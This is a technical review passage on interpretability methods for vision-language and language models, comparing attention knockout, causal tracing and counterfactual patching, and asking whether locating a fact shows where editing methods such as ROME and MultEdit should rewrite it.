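- Kim and colleagues scored only the verbs in a video model's answer, each at the moment when the model generates it. As the answer grew, the last position relied more on the earlier part of the answer and less on the question and the video. Some of this could simply reflect the greater length of the text available to read.
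- In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), researchers let the model read the image for a chosen number of answer tokens and then blocked it. This can show at what point in an answer the model stops needing the picture.
- Testa and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of a correct caption and a false one for a video. They also reported how often a knockout made the model switch its choice.

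### Reading, describing and reasoning

Saporita and colleagues used their adjusted score to compare LLaVA-1.5-13B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama 3.2-11B-Vision, which uses cross-attention. The models answered questions about text in photographs, described pictures, and reasoned step by step about charts. The researchers again used windows of nine layers and included only correct answers.

In all three models, image information reached the text positions mainly in the early to middle layers. This happened in two stages in LLaVA but in a single stage in the other two models, starting at the first cross-attention layers in Llama 3.2-Vision and occurring in the middle layers in Qwen2.5-VL. The account in which a general impression of the image is followed by more detailed information about the object may therefore be specific to LLaVA models.

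The direct route also mattered more than it had on GQA. On tasks that involved reading text in an image or describing a picture, blocking attention from the last position to the image clearly lowered the probability of the answer, mostly in layers after image information had reached the prompt text. This happened even in LLaVA-1.5-13B, where Zhang and colleagues had found almost no direct effect. The task probably explains the difference, since the model and window size are the same. The words on a sign or in a caption don't appear in the prompt, so the model can't simply mark one of them as correct at an earlier position.

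To separate the reasoning from the final answer on charts, the researchers gave the models the complete chain of reasoning and scored only the final answer. Blocking the text's access to the image then had little effect in Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2-Vision, though LLaVA still relied on the image somewhat. This makes sense because the reasoning usually already includes the relevant values. For example, if it lists one bar as 879 and another as 676, the model has the numbers it needs to work out the difference.

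Saporita's and Kim's teams also looked at questions that the models answered wrongly, and found that the routes between image, text and last position were similar to those for correct answers. Restricting the analysis to correct answers therefore probably doesn't distort the overall findings, but a normal-looking route doesn't indicate that the answer is right. In the video model, some errors seemed to arise earlier, when the visual tokens of different frames exchanged information.

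### Measuring information instead of probability

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, changed the measure more radically. They used the six GQA question types but estimated how much information the model's hidden states contain about the answer. At each layer, they averaged the states of all visual tokens and, separately, those of all question tokens. They then split the information in these two averages into four parts:

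- redundant information, which either average provides
- vision-unique information, which only the visual tokens provide
- language-unique information, which only the question tokens provide
- synergy, which is available only from the two together

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, vision-unique information declined through the layers, while language-unique information rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up about 82% of the total at the final layer. The researchers conclude that the model translates visual information into its representation of the text, which would fit the text-mediated route.

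These estimates measure what information the states contain but not whether the model uses it, so Wu and colleagues also ran a knockout experiment on LLaVA-1.6-7B. They blocked attention from the question tokens to the image tokens in all 32 layers. They expected that, if this connection normally carries visual information into the text, blocking it would raise vision-unique information, synergy and the total, because the information would stay in the visual tokens and the model would have to compensate. The table shows the relative changes at the last layer.

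| Question type | Vision-unique | Synergy | Total | Language-unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a relation | +18.1% | +25.9% | +8.6% | +7.7% |
| Logic | +7.7% | +9.8% | +4.1% | +3.8% |
| Position | 0% | +25.2% | +10.0% | +9.5% |
| Compare | −86.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −0.4% |
| Choose an attribute | +6.0% | −5.0% | −2.1% | −3.3% |
| Choose a category | +4.5% | −3.9% | −0.9% | −2.7% |

All three predictions hold for only two of the six types. Wu and colleagues attribute the exceptions to differences between the tasks. For instance, they suggest that the questions about attributes and categories have more redundant information, so the model has alternative routes.

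The last column is a more serious problem. With the connection blocked in every layer, the question tokens can contain almost no information from the image, so whatever they still reveal about the answer has to come from the wording of the question. If language-unique information were mostly translated visual information, it should have fallen sharply, but it changed by less than 10% and rose for half of the question types. Either the estimate mostly measures something else, or the block didn't work as described.

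The estimates also have problems. Wu and colleagues define redundant information as the smaller of the amounts that the two averages provide separately. By that definition, at least one of vision-unique and language-unique information must always be zero, yet their tables list positive values for both in most tasks. They also state that synergy stays below 2% of the total at the last layer, but the values in their table for LLaVA-1.5-7B give between 2.5% and 11%. They do warn that the absolute amounts should be treated with caution.

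Reporting the answer's probability before and after the block would help determine what went wrong. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the same connection in only a few early layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B, the probability fell by about 60%. If it barely fell here, with all 32 layers blocked, the intervention probably failed. If it fell sharply while language-unique information stayed the same, the model can't be using that information to answer.

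## Do restoring states and blocking attention give the same answer?

Most of the evidence about routes comes from blocking connections, which tests whether the model's answer depends on them. Causal tracing tests whether restoring a state is enough to recover the answer, so the two tests can disagree even if both work as intended.

Suppose the last position can learn that a picture shows a dog by either of two routes, directly from the visual tokens or through the question, and each route is enough on its own. In another model, the last position needs both routes, perhaps because one supplies the object and the other supplies what the question asks about it. An experimenter would find the following:

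| Intervention | Either route is enough | The model needs both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Damage the input, restore one route | The answer returns | The answer doesn't return |
| Leave the input intact, block one route | The answer stays | The answer disappears |
| Leave the input intact, block both routes | The answer disappears | The answer disappears |

Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to the OR and AND gates of a logic circuit. If either route is enough (OR), restoring them one at a time reveals both, while blocking them one at a time suggests that neither matters. If the model needs both routes (AND), the opposite happens.

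Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the assumption, made in most such experiments, that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. When two causes are each enough to produce the same effect, neither passes this test. Mueller argues that this situation, which philosophers call overdetermination, makes researchers systematically miss redundant parts of a network.

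Redundancy is often only partial. Some language models have backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disables another head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Suppose a connection adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and the answer has a probability of 0.70. Without a backup, blocking the connection lowers the probability to 0.24, a relative change of −66%. With a 70% backup, the logit falls by only 0.6 and the probability to 0.56, a relative change of −20%, even though the connection contributes the same amount.

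Blocking attention can also suggest a chain of information flow that isn't there. In an example that Mueller quotes, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and lives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder. Similarly, blocking attention from the question to the image may harm the prediction, and so may blocking attention from the last position to the question, even if no image information reaches the answer by that path. The last position might only get what is being asked from the question's positions, and the first block might do harm by disrupting that information. A more direct test is to give the question's positions the states they would have with a different picture, and see whether the answer changes to match that picture.

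### Which picture does the answer follow?

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* reports this test, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. The test used three tasks: recognising an object, judging where one object is relative to another, and locating an object within the image. Each task had a version with drawings of coloured shapes and one with photographs.

They built counterfactual pairs by asking the same question about two pictures with different right answers. In the drawings, they changed only the shape or its position. For the two spatial tasks with photographs, they flipped the image so that left became right. For recognition, they used photographs of different objects. They kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly with both pictures.

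They then ran the model on the first picture, saved its hidden states, and copied those of either all the visual tokens, all the question's tokens, or the last position into a run on the second picture. Their restoration score is the recovery rate of the answer that fits the first picture, clipped to between 0 and 1.

In the most direct comparison, they kept the visual tokens from one picture and replaced the question's states in every layer with those from a run with the other picture. The table shows which picture the model's answer matched.

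| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Answer follows the visual tokens | Answer follows the question's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Spatial relation | Shapes | 200 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Spatial relation | Photographs | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Location | Shapes | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Location | Photographs | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

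So the same model seems to recognise objects through the direct route and judge spatial relations through the text-mediated route. Copying states one layer at a time supports this. For spatial relations, the answer depends on the visual tokens in the early layers, the question's tokens in the middle layers, and the last position in the final layers. For recognition, copying the question's states has no effect at any layer.

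The model locates an object by the direct route in drawings and by the text-mediated route in photographs. The researchers suggest that a photograph contains other objects, so the model may first have to find the one in the question. But drawings differ from photographs in many other ways, so adding more shapes to the drawings would test this explanation.

The route also depends on whether the prompt lists the possible answers. When the researchers added "Answer only with" followed by the options, copying the question's states in the middle layers began to change which object the model named. Rewording the question without listing answers didn't change the route in any task. Kim and colleagues' video experiments also suggested that listing the options strengthens the text-mediated route.

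Results were similar for Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern with somewhat lower restoration scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed only in using the text-mediated route for location even in drawings.

These percentages show which source determines the answer when the two conflict, but in an ordinary run the sources agree. Suppose the visual tokens add 6 to the logit difference in favour of the answer they support, and the question's states add 3. If an experimenter makes them conflict, the logit difference favours the visual tokens' answer by 3, and the answer that the question's states support gets a probability of only about 5%. The restoration score would then be about 0.05, but the recovery measured by the logit difference would be a third, which matches the share of the evidence that the question's states supply. A result of 0% therefore doesn't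 show that the question's states contribute nothing in an ordinary run.

### Blocking the route that the model follows

The researchers also used attention knockout on the same tasks, blocking each connection in every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Pictures | Last position can't read the image | Question can't read the image | Last position can't read the question |
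|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Spatial relation | Shapes | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Spatial relation | Photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Location | Shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Location | Photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The two methods broadly agree on spatial relations but disagree completely on recognition. When states are restored in recognition tasks, the answer nearly always follows the visual tokens, yet the model does just as well when attention from the last position to those tokens is blocked.

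The researchers found out why by replacing the picture with random noise and copying in the question's states, in every layer, from a run on the real picture. The model then recognised the object in 82% of photographs, or 92% with a plain black or white image instead of noise. It was right about 95% of the time on the spatial tasks with photographs, and always right on all the drawings. So the question's states contain enough information to recognise the object, even though the answer follows the visual tokens when the two conflict.

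Accuracy is a lenient measure here because the researchers considered only the valid answers to each task. When the model was asked to locate a shape, its top word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, but "center" wasn't one of the four valid answers. The correct answer always ranked highest among those four, so accuracy was 100%, even though the restoration score was only 0.08.

Shape recognition in Qwen3-VL closely resembles the example in which either route is enough. The researchers describe the model as rerouting when they block the direct route, but this needn't mean that it processes the picture differently. In the noise experiment, the question's states came from an ordinary run, so they already contained the information. Under knockout, the last position may rely more on the states it can still attend to.

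This bears on two conflicting findings. Zhang and colleagues saw almost no effect from blocking the direct route, while Neo and colleagues saw a clear one. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* includes Neo and colleagues' questions among its recognition tests. On these questions, blocking the direct route in Qwen3-VL did no harm, although 96.7% of the model's answers followed the visual tokens. A near-zero result like Zhang and colleagues' therefore can't rule out that the model normally uses the direct route.

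But redundancy may not fully explain the results for LLaVA, the model family that both teams studied. Blocking attention from the question to the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered its accuracy at recognising shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without an image. Blocking the direct route lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. The direct route was still open in the first test but couldn't supply the answer, even though copying states had suggested that LLaVA uses it for recognition. Either LLaVA needs the text-mediated route, or cutting the question off from hundreds of visual tokens damages its processing in some other way.

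### Damaging the image or restoring the text

Bhutani and colleagues degraded photographs until models answered wrongly, then compared restoring states with blocking attention, layer by layer, in seven vision-language models. They define the repair limit as the layer after which restoring all the visual tokens recovers less than half as many correct answers as restoring them at the start.

On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, restoring the visual tokens brought back 92–100% of the answers at the first layer tested and at most 2% at the last. Restoring the text positions after the image brought back 1–3% at the first layer and 99–100% at the last.

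The visual tokens keep their information after the repair limit. In the five models that Bhutani and colleagues probed, a classifier could still predict the answer from these tokens at the deepest layer tested. Its accuracy on degraded photographs was 79–89% of its accuracy on clean ones. Restoring the same tokens at that layer recovered at most 1.2% of the answers, so the rest of the model hardly uses them by that point.

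Bhutani and colleagues also prove that damaging all the visual tokens is the same intervention as restoring all the text. At any layer, the hidden states fall into three groups: those before the image (P), those of the image (I), and those of the text after it (T). P is identical in both runs, because those positions can't attend to the image. The two interventions then produce:

- damaging the image in the clean run: P, degraded I, clean T
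- restoring the text in the degraded run: P, degraded I, clean T

Both interventions produce the same combination of text and image states, so every later layer computes the same thing. If restoring the text states at some layer brings back 30% of the answers, damaging the image states there in the clean run must leave the same 30% intact. The visual tokens are therefore needed at a layer exactly when the text states at that layer aren't enough to produce the answer.

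This equality holds only if the experimenter replaces complete hidden states at a single layer and the two groups cover everything after P. It doesn't apply to a single token, the output of one MLP or a blocked connection. In those cases, testing what is sufficient and testing what is necessary can still give different results.

In each model, restoring the text states starts to work before restoring the image states stops working. Between those two points, restoring either group can be enough. Bhutani and colleagues call this range the redundancy band. The decimals in the table come from interpolating between layers.

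| Model | Layers | Restoring the text recovers half from | Restoring the image recovers half until | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 3.1-24B | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 | 2.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 4.4 |

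If each answer depended on only one group at every layer, the two shares would add up to 100% and both pass 50% at the same layer. The bands therefore show that some answers, though perhaps not most, can return with either restoration. At a layer where each restoration brings back 60% of the answers, as few as 20% might return in both cases.

### Comparing the repair limit with knockout

Bhutani and colleagues then ran attention knockout on three of the models. In the clean run, they blocked attention from all the text after the image to the image itself, from a chosen layer upwards. They looked for the earliest starting layer that preserved half of the answers that depend on the image.

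In LLaVA, this happened at layer 10.1, almost at the repair limit of 10.0. In Qwen2-VL, it happened at 12.9, compared with a limit of 14.1. The largest gap was in Gemma 4 on MMBench (22.3 compared with 26.4), but on the GQA questions it had almost no gap (22.6 and 22.4). Only LLaVA's results were precise enough to count as equivalent by the researchers' standard, which allowed a difference of two layers.

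The layer given by knockout should arguably match the layer at which restoring the text becomes effective, since both depend on when the text positions have received enough information from the image. The two differ by 0.2 layers in Gemma 4 on MMBench, 0.6 in Qwen2-VL and 1.4 in LLaVA. Knockout gives the later layer in all three models, perhaps because a degraded photograph still supplies some information that knockout removes.

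The grey-image test on clean photographs gave similar results. Half of the image-dependent answers survived when the replacement happened 0.3 to 7.6 layers before the repair limit, depending on the model. Using the average gap in six models to predict the limit in the seventh gave an average error of 1.5 layers, compared with 3.7 layers when assuming the same relative depth in every model. The layer at which half the answers survive on clean images therefore helps predict the repair limit on damaged ones, but the two can be several layers apart.

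### Getting around a blocked connection

Even if an experimenter blocks a connection in every layer, the information can still arrive by another route. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues measured this in *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), while studying whether a question should come before or after the image. They blocked what the last position could read in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, using 250 yes/no examples. The table shows the model's accuracy.

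| Last position can't read | Question before the image | Question after the image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 57.6% | 58.8% |
| The question | 58.0% | 53.2% |
| The image | 48.0% | 58.8% |
| Random text of the same length | 58.0% | 58.0% |

Information from the question can still reach the last position through the tokens in between, such as punctuation, which Abhinandan and colleagues call relay tokens. The fall from 58.8% to 53.2% therefore measures only the effect of direct attention from the last position to the question.

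If guessing gives 50%, the model started only 8.8 points above chance, and the 5.6-point fall removed almost two thirds of that margin.

When the question came first, blocking attention to it had no effect. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the answer doesn't draw on the question in this order. But by their own relay argument, the visual tokens could be passing on information from the question. They can attend to the question when it comes first, and the researchers show that the tokens' states change with it. Blocking the image would then remove both the picture and the information those tokens had taken from the question.

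One way to test for a detour is to block both paths at once. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did this for the safety judgements of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, using their pairs of requests and their pairs of pictures. For each pair, they calculated the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" on the safe input and on the unsafe input, then measured how much of the gap between these two values remained after a block. The ranges cover the three models.

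| Blocked connection | Pairs that differ in a word | Pairs that differ in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Last position reading the changed word, or the whole image | At least 92% remains | At least 92% remains |
| Later text reading the changed word, or the whole image | 55–70% | 24–56% |
| Last position reading that later text | 18–51% | 32–73% |
| Last position reading both the later text and the changed word | 12–20% | Not tested |

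Blocking the direct connection to the changed word removes at most 8% of the gap, but it has a larger effect when attention to the later text is also blocked. The direct connection therefore seems to be a weak backup. Tests that block one connection at a time would miss this.

This score compares two inputs under the same block, so general damage that affects both equally cancels out. The relative change in the probability of a single answer still includes that damage.

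Restoring states leads to the same conclusion as blocking attention. When the researchers copied states from the safe input into the unsafe run, states at the text after the image had their largest effect in the middle layers, with a recovery rate of 0.59–0.94. The last position had almost no effect (0.01–0.03) until 54–70% of the way up the network, and nearly full effect after that (0.91–0.96). Copying unsafe states into the safe run moved this transition by at most two layers. So for safety judgements, tests of what is enough and what is necessary all favour the text-mediated route. A safety judgement, like a spatial relation, requires the model to relate things to each other, here the picture and the request.

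The researchers supported this result by strengthening the route. In 61 of 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe picture to be safe, it could still answer a plain question about the dangerous detail, such as whether the traffic light was red. In almost all of these cases, the model had also judged the safe version correctly, and the states of the text after the image moved towards "unsafe" only 9–20% as far as in correctly judged pairs. Increasing this text's attention to the visual tokens that pushed it most towards "unsafe" corrected 32 of 59 such errors, while the alternatives the researchers tried corrected at most 18. The same change in later layers corrected only one, as expected if information has to pass from the image to the text before it passes from the text to the last position.

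### What a small or a large change allows one to conclude

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that intervening on a component supports claims about the intervention's effect on the prompts tested. The intervention doesn't by itself show that the component alone is responsible for a behaviour.

If blocking a connection changes the answer's probability by only −2%, the model hardly needs that connection for these prompts in the layers tested. This result can help someone who wants to save computation by removing visual tokens from the upper layers. But the model may still use the connection when nothing is blocked, as recognition in Qwen3-VL demonstrates. Copying states from a counterfactual picture can show whether the answer changes with those states, and blocking several routes together can show whether another route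 was compensating for the blocked one.

A change of −60% shows that the rest of the model can't fully make up for the blocked connection, though it may make up for much of what the connection normally contributes. The change doesn't show which information was lost, or whether the connection would be enough without the others. As with LLaVA's drop on shapes, some of the change may come from disrupting the question itself.

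The missing test for shape recognition in Qwen3-VL is to block both routes at once, including any path through the prompt template's tokens. If accuracy then fell from 100% to the 24.5% the model scores without a picture, that would show that each route can substitute for the other. If accuracy stayed higher, image information must be reaching the answer by a path that neither block covers.

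## Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

To correct a model's mistake permanently, someone has to change its weights, and causal tracing seemed to show which ones. Meng and colleagues' argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Restoring the middle MLPs at the subject's last token brings back much of the right answer's probability, so the answer depends on what these MLPs add.
2. If these MLPs store the fact, rewriting one of them should change the fact, however the question is worded, and leave other facts alone.
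3. Rewriting one of them does this.
4. So these MLPs store the fact.

A successful edit shows that a layer stores a fact only if the same edit would have failed in a layer that doesn't store it. Most of the later work tests this assumption.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues' editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), relies on their view of an MLP's second matrix, W, as a lookup table. The key is the vector that enters W at the subject's last token, and the value is the vector that comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the procedure is as follows:

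1. Find the key, k*. The experimenter puts 50 short random texts in front of "Space Needle", runs the model on each, and averages the vectors that enter W at "Needle".
2. Find the new value, v*. The experimenter adjusts the MLP's output at "Needle" by gradient descent until the model predicts "Paris". A second term in the objective keeps the predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats it as a tower.
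3. Change W so that it maps k* to v*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C, which the experimenter estimates from Wikipedia text, describes which directions are common among ordinary keys. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k*.

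This procedure requires only a key that distinguishes the Space Needle from other subjects and an output that makes the later layers produce "Paris". It doesn't involve finding the old fact, so a layer with no information about Seattle might supply both the key and the output.

Edits can also fail for reasons unrelated to storage. If the denominator of Λ is close to zero, the change to W becomes very large. *KnowledgeDebugger* reports that, in GPT-2 XL, an edit placing China in Antarctica raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text about 50-fold. Such failures tend to happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, and a later version of ROME fixes them.

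### The evidence from GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts from CounterFact, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After this edit, GPT-2 XL described Curie as a physician even in differently worded texts, but still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy. The other methods they tried either failed on new wordings or also changed the model's answers about other subjects. For example, GPT-J learned all the false facts when fine-tuned on them, but then got nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects wrong.

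They also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over to new wordings best at layer 18, close to where the MLP effects had peaked in causal tracing. They took this match as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

However, both curves are averages over many facts, so they could peak at the same layer even if the trace of an individual fact did not predict where to edit that fact.

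### One fact at a time

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact by restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers, and took the recovery rate at the most effective position. They then used ROME to replace the fact with a false one, at nine of the model's 28 layers in turn. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, which uses the probability of the false answer:

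rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

This score divides by the largest possible rise, so it can't exceed 1, whereas the relative change in prediction probability divides by the old probability.

Editing a layer, as measured by rewrite score, generally worked no better for facts with a stronger trace there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

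These figures need care because ROME succeeded at almost every layer. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. That leaves little variation for tracing to explain, and most of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at layer 28. But the finding also held when Hase and colleagues measured success on paraphrased prompts, a harder test. There, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

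The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and when facts were located by setting MLP outputs to zero. Tracing added 0.2 points for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a link between tracing and editing should be easiest to find.

### Making the edit resemble the trace

Tracing might be a poor guide to inserting a false fact but a good guide to some other kind of edit. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four alternatives, illustrated here with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". They used ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the change over several layers), and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table shows how much of the variance in rewrite scores tracing explained beyond the choice of layer, in percentage points.

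| Task | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer ("Sweden") | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Insert the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Make "Spain" more likely | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noisy | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

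Causal tracing added almost nothing for erasing a fact, although that is where it might be expected to help most. The clearest link between tracing and editing is in the last row, where the edit has the same noisy input and goal as causal tracing. This task has little practical use, and even for it, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the traces and always edit an early-to-middle layer. They attribute the link to the noisy input, since changing the target answer, or raising its probability instead of lowering it, made little difference in the other tasks.

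### Why an edit can work where the trace is weak

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override other layers' contributions, because each position's hidden state is a running total of what the layers add. They write: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, causal tracing shows where the model carries information in a particular run, while editing shows where changing the weights is effective. They still credit tracing with identifying the subject's last token, which is also the best token for ROME on average.

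This is compatible with part of Meng and colleagues' hypothesis, which allowed any middle MLP to store any fact. But if any of them could, a successful edit in one doesn't show that the original fact was there. It is also unclear whether layers are so interchangeable. Meng's team cites a 2021 study of layer order by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that exchanging layers changes little, while Hase's team cites the same study as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

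Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, propose a more specific mechanism. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of an MLP turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of its input dimensions have no effect on its output. Suppose the input differs between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum along one of these disconnected directions. A change along another direction, which they call dormant, would alter the answer, but the two landmarks have the same value along it.

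Suppose the Eiffel Tower's input is (0, 0) and the Colosseum's is (2, 0), where the first number is the value along the disconnected direction and the second is the value along the dormant one. If an experimenter copies the whole input from the Colosseum, the dormant value stays at 0 and the MLP's output doesn't change. But if the experimenter copies only the component along the diagonal between the two directions, the input becomes (1, 1). The dormant value is now 1, although it is 0 for both landmarks, and the answer may change to "Rome".

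Makelov and colleagues found such directions for real facts. Copying a single component often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the component's disconnected part. Copying the MLP's whole input to that matrix also had a negligible effect. They showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL closely resemble this kind of intervention. They expect a working rank-one edit to exist in any MLP between the point where the model retrieves a fact and the point where it uses it, whether or not that MLP helps recall the fact.

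The resemblance is strongest above layer 18, where Meng and colleagues' edits generalised best. The mechanism therefore explains why edits succeed in later layers better than it explains what happens at the early site.

An example in *KnowledgeDebugger* also suggests that an edit can bypass the original recall, though it covers only one fact. For "Elon Musk was born in", the logit lens first shows a word related to South Africa among GPT-2 XL's top ten predictions at layer 39, and "South" ranks first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changes the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranks first by layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced one stored birthplace with another, the new answer would probably have appeared at a similar depth to the old one.

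### Rewording the fact

Tracing would also be a poor guide to editing if its result depended on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* includes three prompts that GPT-2 XL completes with "Paris":

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

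Three wordings of the Space Needle fact gave layers 18, 14 and 14. That makes six prompts about two facts in one small model. The tool's developers note that the results tended to fall in the same region of the model. They mention similar patterns for other facts but give no figures, and they say firm conclusions would need a thorough study.

Both prompts begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so the causal mask makes the clean hidden states at "Tower" identical. The peak's shift between layers 16 and 20 must therefore come from how the rest of the prompt uses the information, or from the noise and the difficulty of choosing one layer from a broad peak.

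### Edits in random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the assumption behind the original argument most directly, although they studied truthfulness instead of individual facts. Following an existing method, they selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads from which a probe could best tell true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector to each selected head's output. This made the model's answers more truthful, and doing the same to randomly chosen heads had much less effect. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that the selected heads matter for truthfulness.

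But the method derives each vector from the same data as the probes, so it may produce poor edits for the other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit for a given set of heads. With these edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective as training all the heads, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

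They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence of where something is stored. Their numbers don't carry over to ROME, because a general tendency such as truthfulness may be easier to change from many places than a specific fact. But one clear case of edits succeeding in arbitrary places is enough to show that success alone can't establish where something is stored, which applies to ROME too.

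### Edits that last

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply that locating facts can help, given a different method and a stricter test. They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning the components that causal tracing selected often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worked worse.

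They argue that methods based only on the final answer tend to select components that extract a fact and put it into words, leaving the fact in earlier layers. They instead searched for the MLPs that look up the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they chose the layers where a probe's ability to identify the sport rises fastest.

They then changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions about the new facts, edits to the lookup MLPs beat edits to any other selection by more than 40%. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs.

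The advantage was much smaller when they changed the sport of every player of one game, and most selections did about equally well there. The retraining test was also informative for only one task. On CounterFact, for example, the original facts were hard to recover whichever components they edited.

These results suggest a better test of whether a fact is stored at the edited location, which is to check whether the edit still works in a new format or after retraining. Fewer edits pass this test than can change the answer to a familiar prompt. Even with these results, a successful edit doesn't show that the fact is stored there.

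### Correcting LLaVA

Basu and colleagues extended the original argument to vision-language models. Their traces had pointed to LLaVA's early MLPs at the words that refer to the image, such as "this building", so their editing method, MultEdit, rewrites the second matrix of one of these MLPs.

The key k is the vector that enters the matrix at the last of these words, and the new value z* is an output that makes the right answer likely. If W′ is the original matrix, MultEdit chooses the W that minimises:

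‖Wk − z*‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

The first term makes the matrix map the key to the new value, and the second keeps it close to the original. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

W = W′ + (z* − W′k)kᵀ / (kᵀk + λ)

This is also a rank-one update. Unlike ROME, it doesn't use the matrix C to protect other keys, and it moves the output towards z* without reaching it unless λ is zero.

Basu and colleagues applied MultEdit to about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, and separately to questions about rare landmarks.

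| Measure | Wrong answers | Rare landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer after the edit | 0.82 (from 0.07) | 0.83 |
| The same, with the question paraphrased | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Loss of accuracy on unrelated questions | 1.5% | 1.4% |

MultEdit did better than two kinds of fine-tuning on all three measures for the wrong answers. But the unrelated questions came from other datasets, so they only weakly test whether the edit depends on the picture. If the key at "this building" mostly represents the phrase, the edit could make LLaVA give the same city for many other buildings. Testing this would require repeating the question with a photograph of a different building and a new photograph of the same one.

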